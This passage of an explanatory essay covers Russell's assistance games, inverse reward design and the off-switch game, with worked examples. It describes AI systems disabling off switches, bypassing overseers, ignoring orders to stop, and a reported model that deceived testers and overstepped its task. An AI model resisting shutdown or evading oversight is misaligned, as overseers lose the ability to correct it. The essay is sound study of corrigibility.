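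- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives later payoffs less weight.

The game starts with a random state and a random θ. Only Harriet learns θ. In each round, she and Robbie both see the state of the world and choose an action. They get the same payoff, and each sees what the other did. Both strategies can depend on everything that has happened so far, but only Harriet's can also depend on θ. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total payoff, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

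The definition does not require Harriet to teach or Robbie to learn, but they do so when it raises their shared payoff. Economists study a similar relationship between an employer and an employee, which is difficult because the employee has his own interests. Robbie has none. The only problem is that he does not know θ, which Harriet could program into him if she could write it down.

But the game has this feature because it defines Robbie's payoff as Harriet's, which assumes that somebody has already built a machine that obeys the first principle. Some people think the danger lies in training, where a machine may end up with a goal nobody gave it, and nothing in the game prevents that. Hadfield-Menell accepts much of this criticism. He told AXRP, a podcast about research on the risks of AI, that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis. He said that merely designing a system as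 the solution to one, with the technology of 2021, would not meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction, because methods for tracking uncertainty about preferences were not good enough.

The older name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that Russell helped to develop in the late 1990s. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse technique works out from a person's behaviour what reward they were pursuing. Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP that if a robot watches a person get up, wash and drink coffee, and then simply optimises the inferred reward, the next morning it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee too. In an assistance game, it would have the coffee ready while the person was washing.

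That is easy to fix. A deeper problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person doesn't know she is being watched. If Harriet wants Robbie to take over making the coffee, making a cup as efficiently as she can is a poor way to teach Robbie. She would do better to show Robbie where she keeps the spare beans and explain what to do when someone has left the pot on the hotplate. An assistance game allows for this because her strategy can take into account what Robbie will learn from what she does.

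Finding the best strategies for two cooperating players who each have private information generally takes an impractical amount of computation. This game is easier because the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduces the game to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, and that Robbie can play optimally while remembering only the current state and its current probabilities for θ. The reduced problem may still be very hard, especially if Θ has to cover everything people care about.

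### Paperclips and staples

The paper includes a small game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ dollars, with θ between 0 and 1. Harriet knows θ, while Robbie initially considers every value equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. Robbie sees what she has made and then ends the game by making 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

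When Robbie moves, it will learn nothing more, so it acts on the average of its posterior, m. To Robbie, 90 paperclips are worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50m + 50(1 − m) = 50. It therefore makes paperclips if m is above 5/9, staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

Now suppose Robbie responds to two staples by making staples, to two paperclips by making paperclips, and to one of each by making 50 of each. Harriet's total, counting what both of them make, is then

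- 92(1 − θ) if she makes two staples,
- 1 + 50 = 51 if she makes one of each,
- 92θ if she makes two paperclips.

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It is better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). Between those values of θ, Harriet should make one of each.

Robbie's responses also make sense given how Harriet plays. After seeing two staples, Robbie knows that θ is between 0 and 41/92, so m is 0.22 and it should make staples. After two paperclips, m is 0.78, and after one of each, it is 0.5. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so game theorists call the pair of strategies an equilibrium.

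Russell gives the example of θ = 0.49, where Harriet likes staples very slightly more than paperclips. On her own, she would make two staples, worth $1.02, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. But if she makes two staples, Robbie makes 90 more and the total is $46.92. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each and the total is $51.00. Giving up two cents to show Robbie that she has no strong preference leaves her $4.08 better off overall.

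A Robbie that is certain only paperclips count makes 90 of them whatever Harriet does. At θ = 0.49 they are worth $44.10 to her, and her own two staples bring the total to $45.12. The difference between this Robbie and the uncertain one is much larger when she has a stronger preference. At θ = 0.1, the total is worth $10.80 to her with this Robbie and $82.80 with the uncertain one.

The table compares the two with some other possible Robbies. The averages assume that θ really is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

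| Robbie | Total at θ = 0.49 | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that only paperclips count | $45.12 | $46.50 |
| Uncertain, but cannot see what Harriet makes | $51.02 | $51.50 |
| Uncertain and watching, while Harriet chooses as if alone | $46.92 | $69.00 |
| Uncertain and watching, while Harriet teaches | $51.00 | $69.27 |
| Knows θ from the start | $51.02 | $69.28 |

Comparing $69.27 with $46.50 overstates the uncertain Robbie's advantage a little, because "only paperclips count" is as bad a fixed objective as this game allows. A sensible designer who had to fix an objective would choose θ = 0.5. That Robbie would always make 50 of each, like the one in the second row, which is uncertain but can't see. So $5.00 of the improvement comes from making a better guess and $17.77 comes from learning. Deliberate teaching accounts for only 27 cents of that $17.77, because it matters only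 when Harriet is close to indifferent. The last figure may be the most striking. Harriet has only three moves to convey a number that could be anything between 0 and 1, yet she loses less than a cent on average compared with having a Robbie that already knew the number.

In this game, the paperclip maximiser is a Robbie whose prior puts all its probability on θ = 1. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so this Robbie watches Harriet make two staples, learns nothing and makes 90 paperclips. A machine that is willing to learn still cannot learn the truth if its prior excludes it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* accordingly claims only that, under certain assumptions about the prior, a robot playing an assistance game never leaves people worse off.

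The game also relies on Harriet and Robbie interpreting her move the same way. They could use the opposite code, in which two staples mean "make paperclips". This is also an equilibrium, worth $68.28 on average, since Harriet loses only a little by making the wrong things herself. But if she uses the ordinary code and Robbie uses the reversed one, the average falls to $24.80, far worse than with a machine that ignores her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to future work. Hadfield-Menell took it up in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), using another game, where the human is still learning what she likes. There too, a human who uses her actions purely as signals can teach the robot as well as possible, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes them differently. Nobody is likely to misread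 two staples, but a shrug or a long silence is much easier to misread.

In a larger test of teaching, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid in which some places are worth more than others. The robot watches, infers what the places are worth, and then has to act on its own. The first kind of simulated teacher tried only to collect as much reward as possible. She went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that was. The second kind chose her route partly for what the robot would learn from it, and in the paper's illustrated example she visited both of the good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, robots with the second kind of teacher did better on every measure. They also learned most when they expected their teacher to be good but not perfect. A robot that expects random steering learns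 nothing from it, and one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many sets of preferences that lead to the same perfect route. The teachers were all simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well real people would teach.

### An order as evidence

Harriet is more likely to give Robbie an order than to show what she wants by making two staples. Under the standard model, the order "make paperclips" becomes Robbie's whole purpose. In an assistance game, Robbie treats the order as something Harriet did and has to work out why she did it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) works out how a machine could do the same with an objective that a designer has written down in full.

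They assume that a designer tends to write objectives that produce good results in the situations she has in mind. If w is the objective she writes, w\* is what she really wants and M is the environment she is designing for, then

P(w | w\*, M) is proportional to exp(β × V),

where V is how much she would truly value the machine's behaviour in M if it pursued w. The number β measures how good she is at design. At zero she writes objectives at random, and as it grows she gets closer to always choosing the best one. The machine sees w, knows M, and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to the probability of each w\*.

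The environment matters a great deal, as the river example shows. Suppose Harriet can write an objective that ignores the river or one that protects it, and she writes the first. Robbie's prior probability that she cares about the river is 0.2, as before, and β is 1.

If she wrote it for a factory beside a river, her choice is evidence that she does not mind. If she minded, ignoring the river would have given her 5.8 and protecting it 10, so the chance of her ignoring it would have been e^5.8 / (e^5.8 + e^10), or about 0.015. If she did not mind, the chance would have been e^12 / (e^12 + e^10), or about 0.88. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she minds falls from 20 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

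If she wrote it for a factory in a desert, both objectives would have led to the same behaviour, so she was equally likely to write either one, whatever she thought about rivers. The probability stays at 20 per cent. When the company moves Robbie to a site beside a river, Robbie still has the same instructions but does not treat them as evidence of what she thinks about rivers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret each other. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" gathers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similar reasoning gives Robbie a reason not to turn the Earth into paperclips in Bostrom's example. Whoever told it to maximise output had in mind a factory with a limited supply of wire, and more output was better over the range that such a factory could reach. An owner who wanted the universe full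 of paperclips and one who wanted a profitable quarter would both have given that order, so Robbie can't tell from the order which of them it works for.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world called Lavaland. Harriet programs Robbie to cross a grid to a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her objective on a map that is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, without thinking about lava. Robbie then has to cross a map that is 5 per cent lava. If it takes the objective literally, it drives through the lava whenever that is the shortest way. If it reasons backwards from the objective to what Harriet might want, it infers that she could have chosen the same objective for the first map even if she hated lava, so it goes round.

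In the simplest version, Robbie had a sensor that recognised lava, and with this method he reliably avoided it. In a harder version, Robbie had only 50 noisy readings for each square, which Harriet's objective scored after being trained on 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. Robbie still did about as well, because the readings from lava were unlike any in the training samples. All the methods did much worse when Harriet's objective relied on a classifier that first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target and sometimes mistook lava for the target.

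Another version tested whether Robbie would exploit a loophole in its objective. Two sensors had always agreed on the training map, but on the new map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. If Robbie took its objective literally, and that objective used the second sensor, it might head for the lava. When Robbie instead reasoned backwards from the objective to what Harriet wanted, it recognised that she could equally well have meant either sensor, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

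In all these experiments, though, Robbie stayed out of the lava because the researchers had made it averse to risk as well as uncertain. Robbie could not ask Harriet anything once it was on the new map, and a robot that maximises expected utility and can't learn more acts on its average guess. Suppose that crossing a square of lava gains Harriet 1 by avoiding a detour, and that as far as Robbie knows, the lava itself is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her. The lava's average value is zero, so such a robot takes the short cut. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix to the paper that planning this way would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". They instead had Robbie draw a sample of objectives that Harriet might have meant and choose the route that did best under the worst of them. In the example, the worst objective puts lava at −10, which is far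 worse than a detour, so Robbie goes round.

Risk aversion has drawbacks. The same rule also steers Robbie away from "a giant pot of gold", as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, because gold is as unfamiliar as lava. The rule also needs a reference point, since utilities have no natural zero and an option can look safe just because somebody has assigned it zero. Of the several reference points the researchers tried, including staying put, the best was Robbie's typical behaviour on the training map, which amounts to a preference for the familiar. The rule also fits awkwardly with Russell's first principle. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function already accounts for how much Harriet dislikes risk, so a Robbie with extra caution will sometimes choose what it estimates is worse for her. This could still be wise if Robbie has reason to distrust its own probabilities.

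If Robbie can ask Harriet about lava, it needs no special rule to be careful. If she answered that lava was worth +10, Robbie would drive through and gain 11. If she answered −10, it would take the detour and lose nothing. Asking is therefore worth 5.5 on average, while crossing without asking is worth 1, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would stop at the edge of the lava and ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to the designer to be central to solving the whole problem. The lava experiment is good evidence that a machine can work out which parts of its objective to distrust, but weaker evidence for Russell's larger claim that uncertainty makes machines careful, because the caution came from a rule that the researchers added.

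The method has two other built-in limits. Robbie can infer Harriet's preferences only if its prior allows for them, or for something close to them. If it saw terrain only as mixtures of red, green and blue, probably no objective that added up scores for the three colours would match what Harriet wants, and inference would not help. The formula also assumes that designers make random errors, but real designers may all tend to forget the same things.

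Treating orders as evidence also means that Robbie will sometimes disobey them. Hadfield-Menell shows in his thesis that a robot can improve on what a person would achieve alone only if it sometimes departs from her orders. He also shows that if the robot's model of her preferences lacks something she cares about, it will keep making mistakes however long it observes her. A machine that acts on what it infers Harriet meant is better than an obedient one only if its inferences are good. An obedient machine may do something foolish, but it is at least easy to predict.

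### Leaving the rest alone

Russell asks whether a machine this unsure of what people want would do nothing at all when told to fetch some coffee, and he gives two answers.

Most of the uncertainty cancels out. When Harriet asks for coffee, Robbie learns that she values coffee more than it had thought, other things being equal. It may have no idea how she feels about the furniture, the cat or the river. But if it leaves all of these as they were, their value is the same whether or not it fetches the coffee, so it needs to know only that the coffee is worth the trip. Similarly, Robbie can make a thousand boxes of paperclips from the wire in the stockroom without knowing how she values the river, unless its plan would change the river.

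This explains how Robbie can act, but it doesn't give Robbie a reason to leave the river alone. If a change to the river were as likely to please Harriet as to upset her, and by the same amount, its expected value to her would be zero. If Robbie couldn't ask her, it would then change the river to make even one more paperclip.

Russell's other answer supplies the missing reason, which is that people have long acted on their preferences and the world is partly the result. If a path across the factory yard is always clear while weeds grow everywhere else, Robbie can infer that somebody wants it clear without ever seeing anyone pull up a weed. Most things that people have arranged are closer to what they want than a random rearrangement would be. A change that Robbie knows nothing else about is therefore more likely to be bad than good, and its average value is below zero. An ordinary expected-utility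 maximiser would then leave things alone, with no added risk aversion. Russell calls this behaviour "minimally invasive". He adds that even a robot that knows nothing about people's preferences can help by giving them more options, as Robbie would if it repaired the goods lift without knowing what Harriet meant to move.

Russell's proposal improves on the suggestion that a machine should make its ten paperclips and "otherwise let the world go on as usual". That suggestion fails as a strict rule because every factory changes the world a little. Russell needs only a presumption against change, and other evidence can outweigh it. For example, factories warm the air around them, but people keep building them, which is evidence that people tolerate the heat.

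The argument has weak points. The state of the world reflects what people were able to do as well as what they wanted. If the river was already full of acid when Robbie arrived, that may be because nobody could afford a filter. Russell allows for such cases when he says that non-interference is "usually" good. A more worrying weakness is that people value some things they never had to arrange. They did not put the oxygen in the atmosphere, so its presence doesn't reveal a preference the way a weeded path does. Robbie would have to learn from other behaviour, such as running from smoke, that people need oxygen. That evidence is easy to find, but a paperclip maximiser threatens many things that people have always been able to take for granted, and for some of them there will be less evidence.

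### Russell's position in October 2026

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive, and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. His diagnosis predicts that a machine that treats a task as its whole purpose will overstep to finish it, though the test results do not show why this model did so.

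In the same interview Russell called perfect alignment unattainable and regretted the term "value alignment", which he had first used in 2014. InternetUA reports that he also objects to the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. He said fixed goals worked well enough in the laboratory, where a robot could do little more than drive to the lift or greet a visitor and people could foresee most of what might go wrong. They stop working when a machine has many more options and acts in the real world.

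Russell's emphasis has changed since 2016. The paper that introduced assistance games presented them as a formal definition of "the value alignment problem", and ended with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". But his mathematics never required a machine to learn that purpose exactly. In the game of paperclips and staples, a Robbie that has seen Harriet make one of each knows only that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, which is all it needs to know. Small errors do little harm in that game, but they can be ruinous when a powerful machine slightly undervalues water. A machine that can never know exactly what people want has to keep consulting them for as long as it runs.

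Russell also called for compulsory state certification of AI models before they go on the market. He compared them to airliners, which need long testing and a safety certificate before they may carry passengers, and he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development instead. He has long wanted regulation, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he argued that researchers first had to agree on designs for provably beneficial machines so that policymakers would have something concrete to require. In 2022 he was less hopeful about enforcement, because someone who wanted to take over the world could deploy a badly designed system whatever the law required.

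Russell argues that nobody can write a complete list of what people want, so a certifier could not check a model against one. The certifier would have to test for narrower things, such as whether the model deceives its testers, keeps to its task and stops when people tell it to. OpenAI's own tests covered the first two, and the company was free to ignore the results. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but argues that a private company should not have been the one to make it.

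## Why an uncertain machine lets itself be switched off

A certifier can test whether a machine stops when told to, but passing doesn't show that it will stop next time, when it may be more capable and able to interfere with the switch. Russell wants the machine to have a reason to stop. The argument that uncertainty about human preferences gives it one is short enough to check by hand.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, sets out the argument. Hadfield-Menell recalled on the AXRP podcast that the paper came partly out of Russell's talks to other AI researchers, where the ability to turn a machine off kept coming up. The idea of relying on an off switch goes back at least to Alan Turing, who spoke on the radio in 1951 of "turning off the power at strategic moments". But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a skilled machine with a fixed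 goal would try to prevent this, so switching it off might be no easier than beating the champion program AlphaGo at Go.

### Three moves

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single round. Robbie has a possible action, such as booking Harriet a hotel room, and moves first. It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait for Harriet to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

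Let U be the action's value to Harriet, where Robbie being off has value 0. As in any assistance game, only Harriet knows U, and Robbie's payoff is the same as hers.

| Robbie's move | If Harriet would press the switch | If Harriet would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Robbie gets to choose whether the switch works, which may seem odd. When AXRP's host asked why the human doesn't just turn the robot off, Hadfield-Menell replied that he and his colleagues wanted to know when a machine has an incentive to bypass oversight, so the model had to include a way of bypassing it. In practice, a clever enough machine might keep people away from the button.

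Whether Robbie should wait depends on how Harriet decides. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U to her. Waiting is then worth E[πU], where E stands for the average over Robbie's probabilities for U. If Robbie doesn't consult her, it takes the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching itself off, worth 0. The difference is its incentive to defer:

Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0).

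Robbie expects that leaving the decision to Harriet will make her better off if Δ is positive and worse off if Δ is negative.

Robbie's question about the river was a game of this kind. Compared with stopping the line, the overnight run is worth 5.8 − 10 = −4.2 to Harriet if she minds about the river and 12 − 10 = 2 if she doesn't. With a 0.2 probability that she minds, E[U] is 0.76. If Robbie waits for her decision, she gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, so Δ is 0.84, the same as the gain from asking about the river.

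### When Harriet makes no mistakes

Suppose Harriet is rational, meaning here that she allows the action when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative. The paper's first theorem is that Δ is then never negative. It is strictly positive if Robbie thinks the action could either benefit or harm her.

The proof takes four steps.

1. If Robbie waits, Harriet gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. So she always gets whichever of U and 0 is larger.
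2. The larger of the two is at least U and at least 0, whatever U turns out to be.
3. The average result of waiting is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ cannot be negative.
4. If U might be negative, waiting beats acting, because Harriet prevents some harm. If U might be positive, waiting beats switching off, because she lets some good through. If both are possible, waiting beats both.

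The same steps give the size of Δ. Waiting beats acting by the average harm Harriet prevents, and it beats switching off by the average good she lets through. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. In the river example, she prevents 0.2 × 4.2 = 0.84 of harm and lets through 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of good. After she buys the filter, the probability that she minds is 0.5, and the amounts are 2.1 and 1.0. Robbie would now stop the line if left to itself, but it still gains 1.0 by asking, because she might tell it to go ahead.

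The proof holds however confident Robbie is, but Robbie has a positive reason to defer only if it thinks it might be about to do harm. If it thinks the hotel could be worth anything from 10 to 90 to Harriet, it is very uncertain about her preferences but sure that she will approve, so Δ is zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) sets out the version that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. In this version, someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by learning something for free before she chooses. She can still choose whatever she would have chosen without the information, and sometimes she will learn that another option is better. In the off-switch game, the information is Harriet's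 decision, from which Robbie learns whether U is positive or negative.

The analogy between deferring to Harriet and learning what she thinks is imperfect, as Neth points out, because Robbie gives up the option of ignoring her when it defers. If she never makes a mistake, Robbie loses nothing, since it would have followed her decision anyway. But if her signals might mislead it, Robbie can be worse off than if it had kept that option.

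The theorem also requires Harriet's decision to be related to U. Suppose the switch is wired to a faulty relay that lets the action through with a fixed probability p and otherwise cuts the power. Waiting is then worth p × E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching itself off, and E[U], the value of acting immediately, so waiting can't beat the better of those options. Robbie would therefore do well to fix the relay, and to guard against lightning for the same reason. To leave the switch in Harriet's hands, it has to regard her pressing it as evidence about U.

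### The hotel

In *Human Compatible*, Russell works through an example that Neth reproduces. Harriet needs somewhere to stay, and Robbie has found an expensive hotel. As far as Robbie knows, the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely.

Booking at once is worth 10, the middle of the range. If Robbie proposes the hotel and waits, Harriet has a 60 per cent chance of approving it, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If she rejects it, she gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

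Neth adds a case in which Robbie is 90 per cent sure that she will like the hotel, and U ranges from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The last row of the table shows a case in which Robbie is even more confident.

| Range of U | Booking at once | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |

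Robbie defers in every row, but its incentive to defer, Δ, shrinks quickly as the worst case becomes less bad. When the worst case changes from −40 to −10, a bad booking becomes a quarter as likely and, on average, a quarter as bad, so Δ falls to a sixteenth of its previous value.

The game assumes that asking doesn't inconvenience Harriet. If every interruption made her worse off by 1, Robbie should ask in the first row and book without asking in the other two, which is how most people would want an assistant to behave. The game also treats asking for permission and leaving the switch connected as a single move, but Harriet can have a working switch within reach without Robbie ever interrupting her. So a Robbie that is confident enough to book a hotel without asking still gains nothing by disabling the switch, provided Harriet presses it only when she should.

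When Δ is 0.005, though, Robbie's choice can depend on very small considerations. Robbie leaves the switch alone if disabling it takes any real effort, but may be better off disabling it if there is a small chance that Harriet will press it by mistake.

### A machine with no doubts

Now suppose Robbie is certain of U. The averages disappear and the formula becomes

- Δ = −U(1 − π) if U is positive,
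- Δ = Uπ if U is negative.

(The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round.) If the hotel is certainly worth 10 and Harriet approves such bookings 99 times in 100, deferring lowers the expected value by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so Robbie books without her. If the hotel is certainly worth −10 and she would wrongly approve it once in 100 times, Robbie switches itself off. Δ rises to zero only if she is sure to make the right decision. The paper states as a corollary that deferring is optimal for a machine that is certain of U only if the human is perfectly rational. Even then, the machine is indifferent, because it learns nothing from her decision.

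To be certain of U, Robbie must know the relevant facts about Harriet's situation as well as her tastes. It might know exactly how much she likes quiet rooms but not know that builders are about to start work next door. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of gap in knowledge to explain why a machine that knew a person's utility function perfectly might still need an off switch. The person may know a fact that the machine lacks, and so know that its plan would be a disaster.

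The corollary explains the behaviour Russell described to 80,000 Hours, in which a paperclip maximiser carries on while people shout at it to stop. In the game of paperclips and staples, one version of Robbie has a prior under which Harriet values only paperclips. This Robbie plans to convert the Earth into paperclips, and it calculates that U is enormous and has zero probability of being negative. Harriet would certainly press the switch, so π is 0 and Δ is −U, meaning that deferring to her would lose the plan's whole value. The more reliably she would stop it, the more Robbie expects to gain by bypassing her. Her objection can't count as evidence against the plan, so Robbie has to treat it as a mistake.

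Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is even further from the off-switch game, because its payoff doesn't depend on what Harriet wants. Uncertainty about her preferences would give it no reason to let her switch it off. Nor would uncertainty about how many paperclips a plan would yield, unless she happened to press the switch exactly when output was about to fall. The theorem therefore needs Russell's first principle, that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, as much as his second, that it is uncertain what those preferences are.

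### When Harriet makes mistakes

Nobody always presses a switch at the right moment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues next consider a Harriet who errs at random, and more often when little is at stake. The probability that she allows an action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

Here a larger β means she is more prone to error, whereas in the formula for written objectives it meant a better designer. At β = 0 she makes no mistakes, and as β grows her decisions approach a coin toss. With β = 10, she allows more than 99 per cent of actions worth 50, but only 62 per cent of those worth 5.

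They also assume that Robbie's probabilities for U follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The mean is Robbie's best guess at U, and the variance measures its uncertainty. Their second theorem is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely Harriet becomes to allow the action for each extra unit of U. E[π′] is the average slope over Robbie's probabilities, a rough measure of how well her decisions match what is good for her. C is the event that she corrects Robbie, meaning she overrules what it would have done alone. If μ is positive, Robbie would have acted, so a correction means pressing the switch. If μ is negative, Robbie would have switched itself off, so a correction means telling it to go ahead. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, and |μ| is μ without its sign.

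The proof uses a standard fact about the normal distribution, that E[πU] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. When μ is positive, acting alone is worth μ, and subtracting this leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). Here 1 − E[π] is Pr(C), the probability that Harriet presses the switch. When μ is negative, switching off is worth 0, so there is nothing to subtract, and μE[π] equals −|μ|Pr(C).

The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is what Robbie would lose if Harriet corrected it at random. Her corrections aren't random, and the first term measures how much Robbie gains from that. Robbie defers to her when this gain is larger than the loss.

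The theorem also holds for other smooth patterns of error, one of which is easier to calculate by hand. Suppose Harriet misjudges the hotel's value by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 40, and approves the hotel if it looks worthwhile to her. Suppose also that Robbie's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 30, about the same as in the hotel example.

| Robbie's best guess, μ | Harriet's typical error | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ |
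|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 40 | none | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 40 | 5.2 | 8.5 | −3.3 |

In the second row, Harriet misjudges hotels badly, but Robbie still defers to her because it is very unsure whether she would like this one. In the last row, she is just as fallible, but Robbie strongly expects the hotel to be good, so it books without asking.

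When μ is zero, Robbie has no preference between acting and switching off, so it loses nothing by deferring however often Harriet errs, unless E[π′] is negative. Robbie never defers in that case, because Harriet is then, on average, more likely to block an action the better it is for her. Robbie also has less reason to defer when Harriet is predictable. If she approves nearly everything, she may be right nearly every time, but Robbie learns very little from her approval.

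Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the case against deferring with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child "a big red off switch". The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school. If something were wrong with its driving, a toddler would struggle to recognise the problem, let alone respond properly. In the theorem's terms, σ is small, β is large and μ is well above zero. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's difficulty is with reasoning.

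Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that it can apply to an ordinary adult, though. Someone who has not been watching the road needs time to work out what is happening, and until then may make worse decisions than the car's best guess.

The car is right about the toddler, but it reaches its conclusion by comparing its own estimates of how well it and the passenger understand the situation. A machine that overrates itself or underrates Harriet will treat her like the toddler, and it can't use the formula to detect this error. AXRP's host was uneasy about such "calculated deference" for much the same reason, especially where mistakes can't be undone. Hadfield-Menell answered that it suits cases where the designers have probably identified everything relevant to the decision, as with the car. Where they are much less sure, he thought the machine should simply defer, at least for a long initial period.

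Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a "non-negative incentive" to allow itself to be switched off. This is true when the human makes no mistakes, but in the last row of the table, the robot is uncertain and its incentive is negative.

### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) does not assume that Robbie's beliefs follow a bell curve or that Harriet's error rate declines smoothly. Those assumptions make the mathematics easier, but there is no particular reason why they should hold.

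They start from the fact that Harriet has only two options once Robbie has made its proposal. If she picks the wrong one, she does what a perfectly rational person with the opposite preferences would have done. They can therefore model a Harriet who is right 90 per cent of the time as a rational player who has her utility function with probability 0.9 and its reverse with probability 0.1. This works for any pattern of error, even if she misjudges good proposals more often than bad ones.

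Robbie then needs only five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good for Harriet (U is zero or more);
- g, its average value if it is good;
- h, the average harm if it is bad;
- r₊, the probability that she decides correctly if it is good;
- r₋, the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad.

Acting is worth pg − (1 − p)h. Deferring is worth p r₊ g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋)h, the good she lets through minus the harm she fails to stop. So Robbie prefers acting to deferring exactly when

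p(1 − r₊)g > (1 − p) r₋ h.

The left side is the good that Harriet would block by mistake, and the right side is the harm that she would rightly block.

Suppose Harriet is right 90 per cent of the time about both good and bad hotels. In Russell's example, where U runs from −40 to 60, letting her decide would on average lose 0.6 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.8 of value from good bookings and prevent 0.4 × 0.9 × 20 = 7.2 of harm from bad ones, so Robbie defers. If U runs from −10 to 90, it would lose 0.9 × 0.1 × 45 = 4.05 of value and prevent 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.45 of harm, so Robbie books the room.

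Whether Robbie defers depends on which kind of mistake the overseer makes, which the bell curves don't show. The confident Robbie, with U from −10 to 90, gets 40 by acting alone. With a nervous overseer, who stops every bad booking but also a fifth of the good ones, it would get 0.9 × 0.8 × 45 = 32.4, so it doesn't defer. With a careless one, who approves every good booking and half of the bad ones, it would get 40.5 − 0.25 = 40.25, so it defers. A machine that is fairly sure of its own plans will thus accept an overseer who misses half its errors and evade one who catches them all but blocks too many good plans. That is probably the right policy for hotel rooms. For an action that might do irreparable harm, people would usually want the nervous overseer, but Robbie will accept her only if its estimate of h is large enough.

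Wängberg and colleagues describe the game as non-cooperative, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set it up as a game between partners. Robbie still aims only at Harriet's good, but the two may disagree about what that is. If Robbie thinks she is too irrational to judge, it will keep the decision from her for her own sake. This seems to describe the toddler's position. The off-switch game shows when a machine that aims to serve someone's interests will also obey her.

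### More doubt than the evidence supports

A designer who wants a deferential machine might make it more uncertain than it has reason to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine the drawbacks of this by imagining a designer who sells Robbie to customers she has never met. She knows from market research roughly what customers want, and each customer will give Robbie a noisy indication of their own preferences. She could program Robbie to treat these indications as noisier than they are, so that it remains unsure.

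This worked in their simulations, where Δ rose as Robbie became more uncertain. But Robbie was most valuable to its customers when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Beyond that point, extra deference made it less valuable, and its value fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

In an invented example, Robbie may propose one of ten hotels to Harriet. She would enjoy one of them (worth 60 to her) and dislike the other nine (−40 each). She gives a hint that points to the right hotel 90 per cent of the time, and she never approves a bad hotel.

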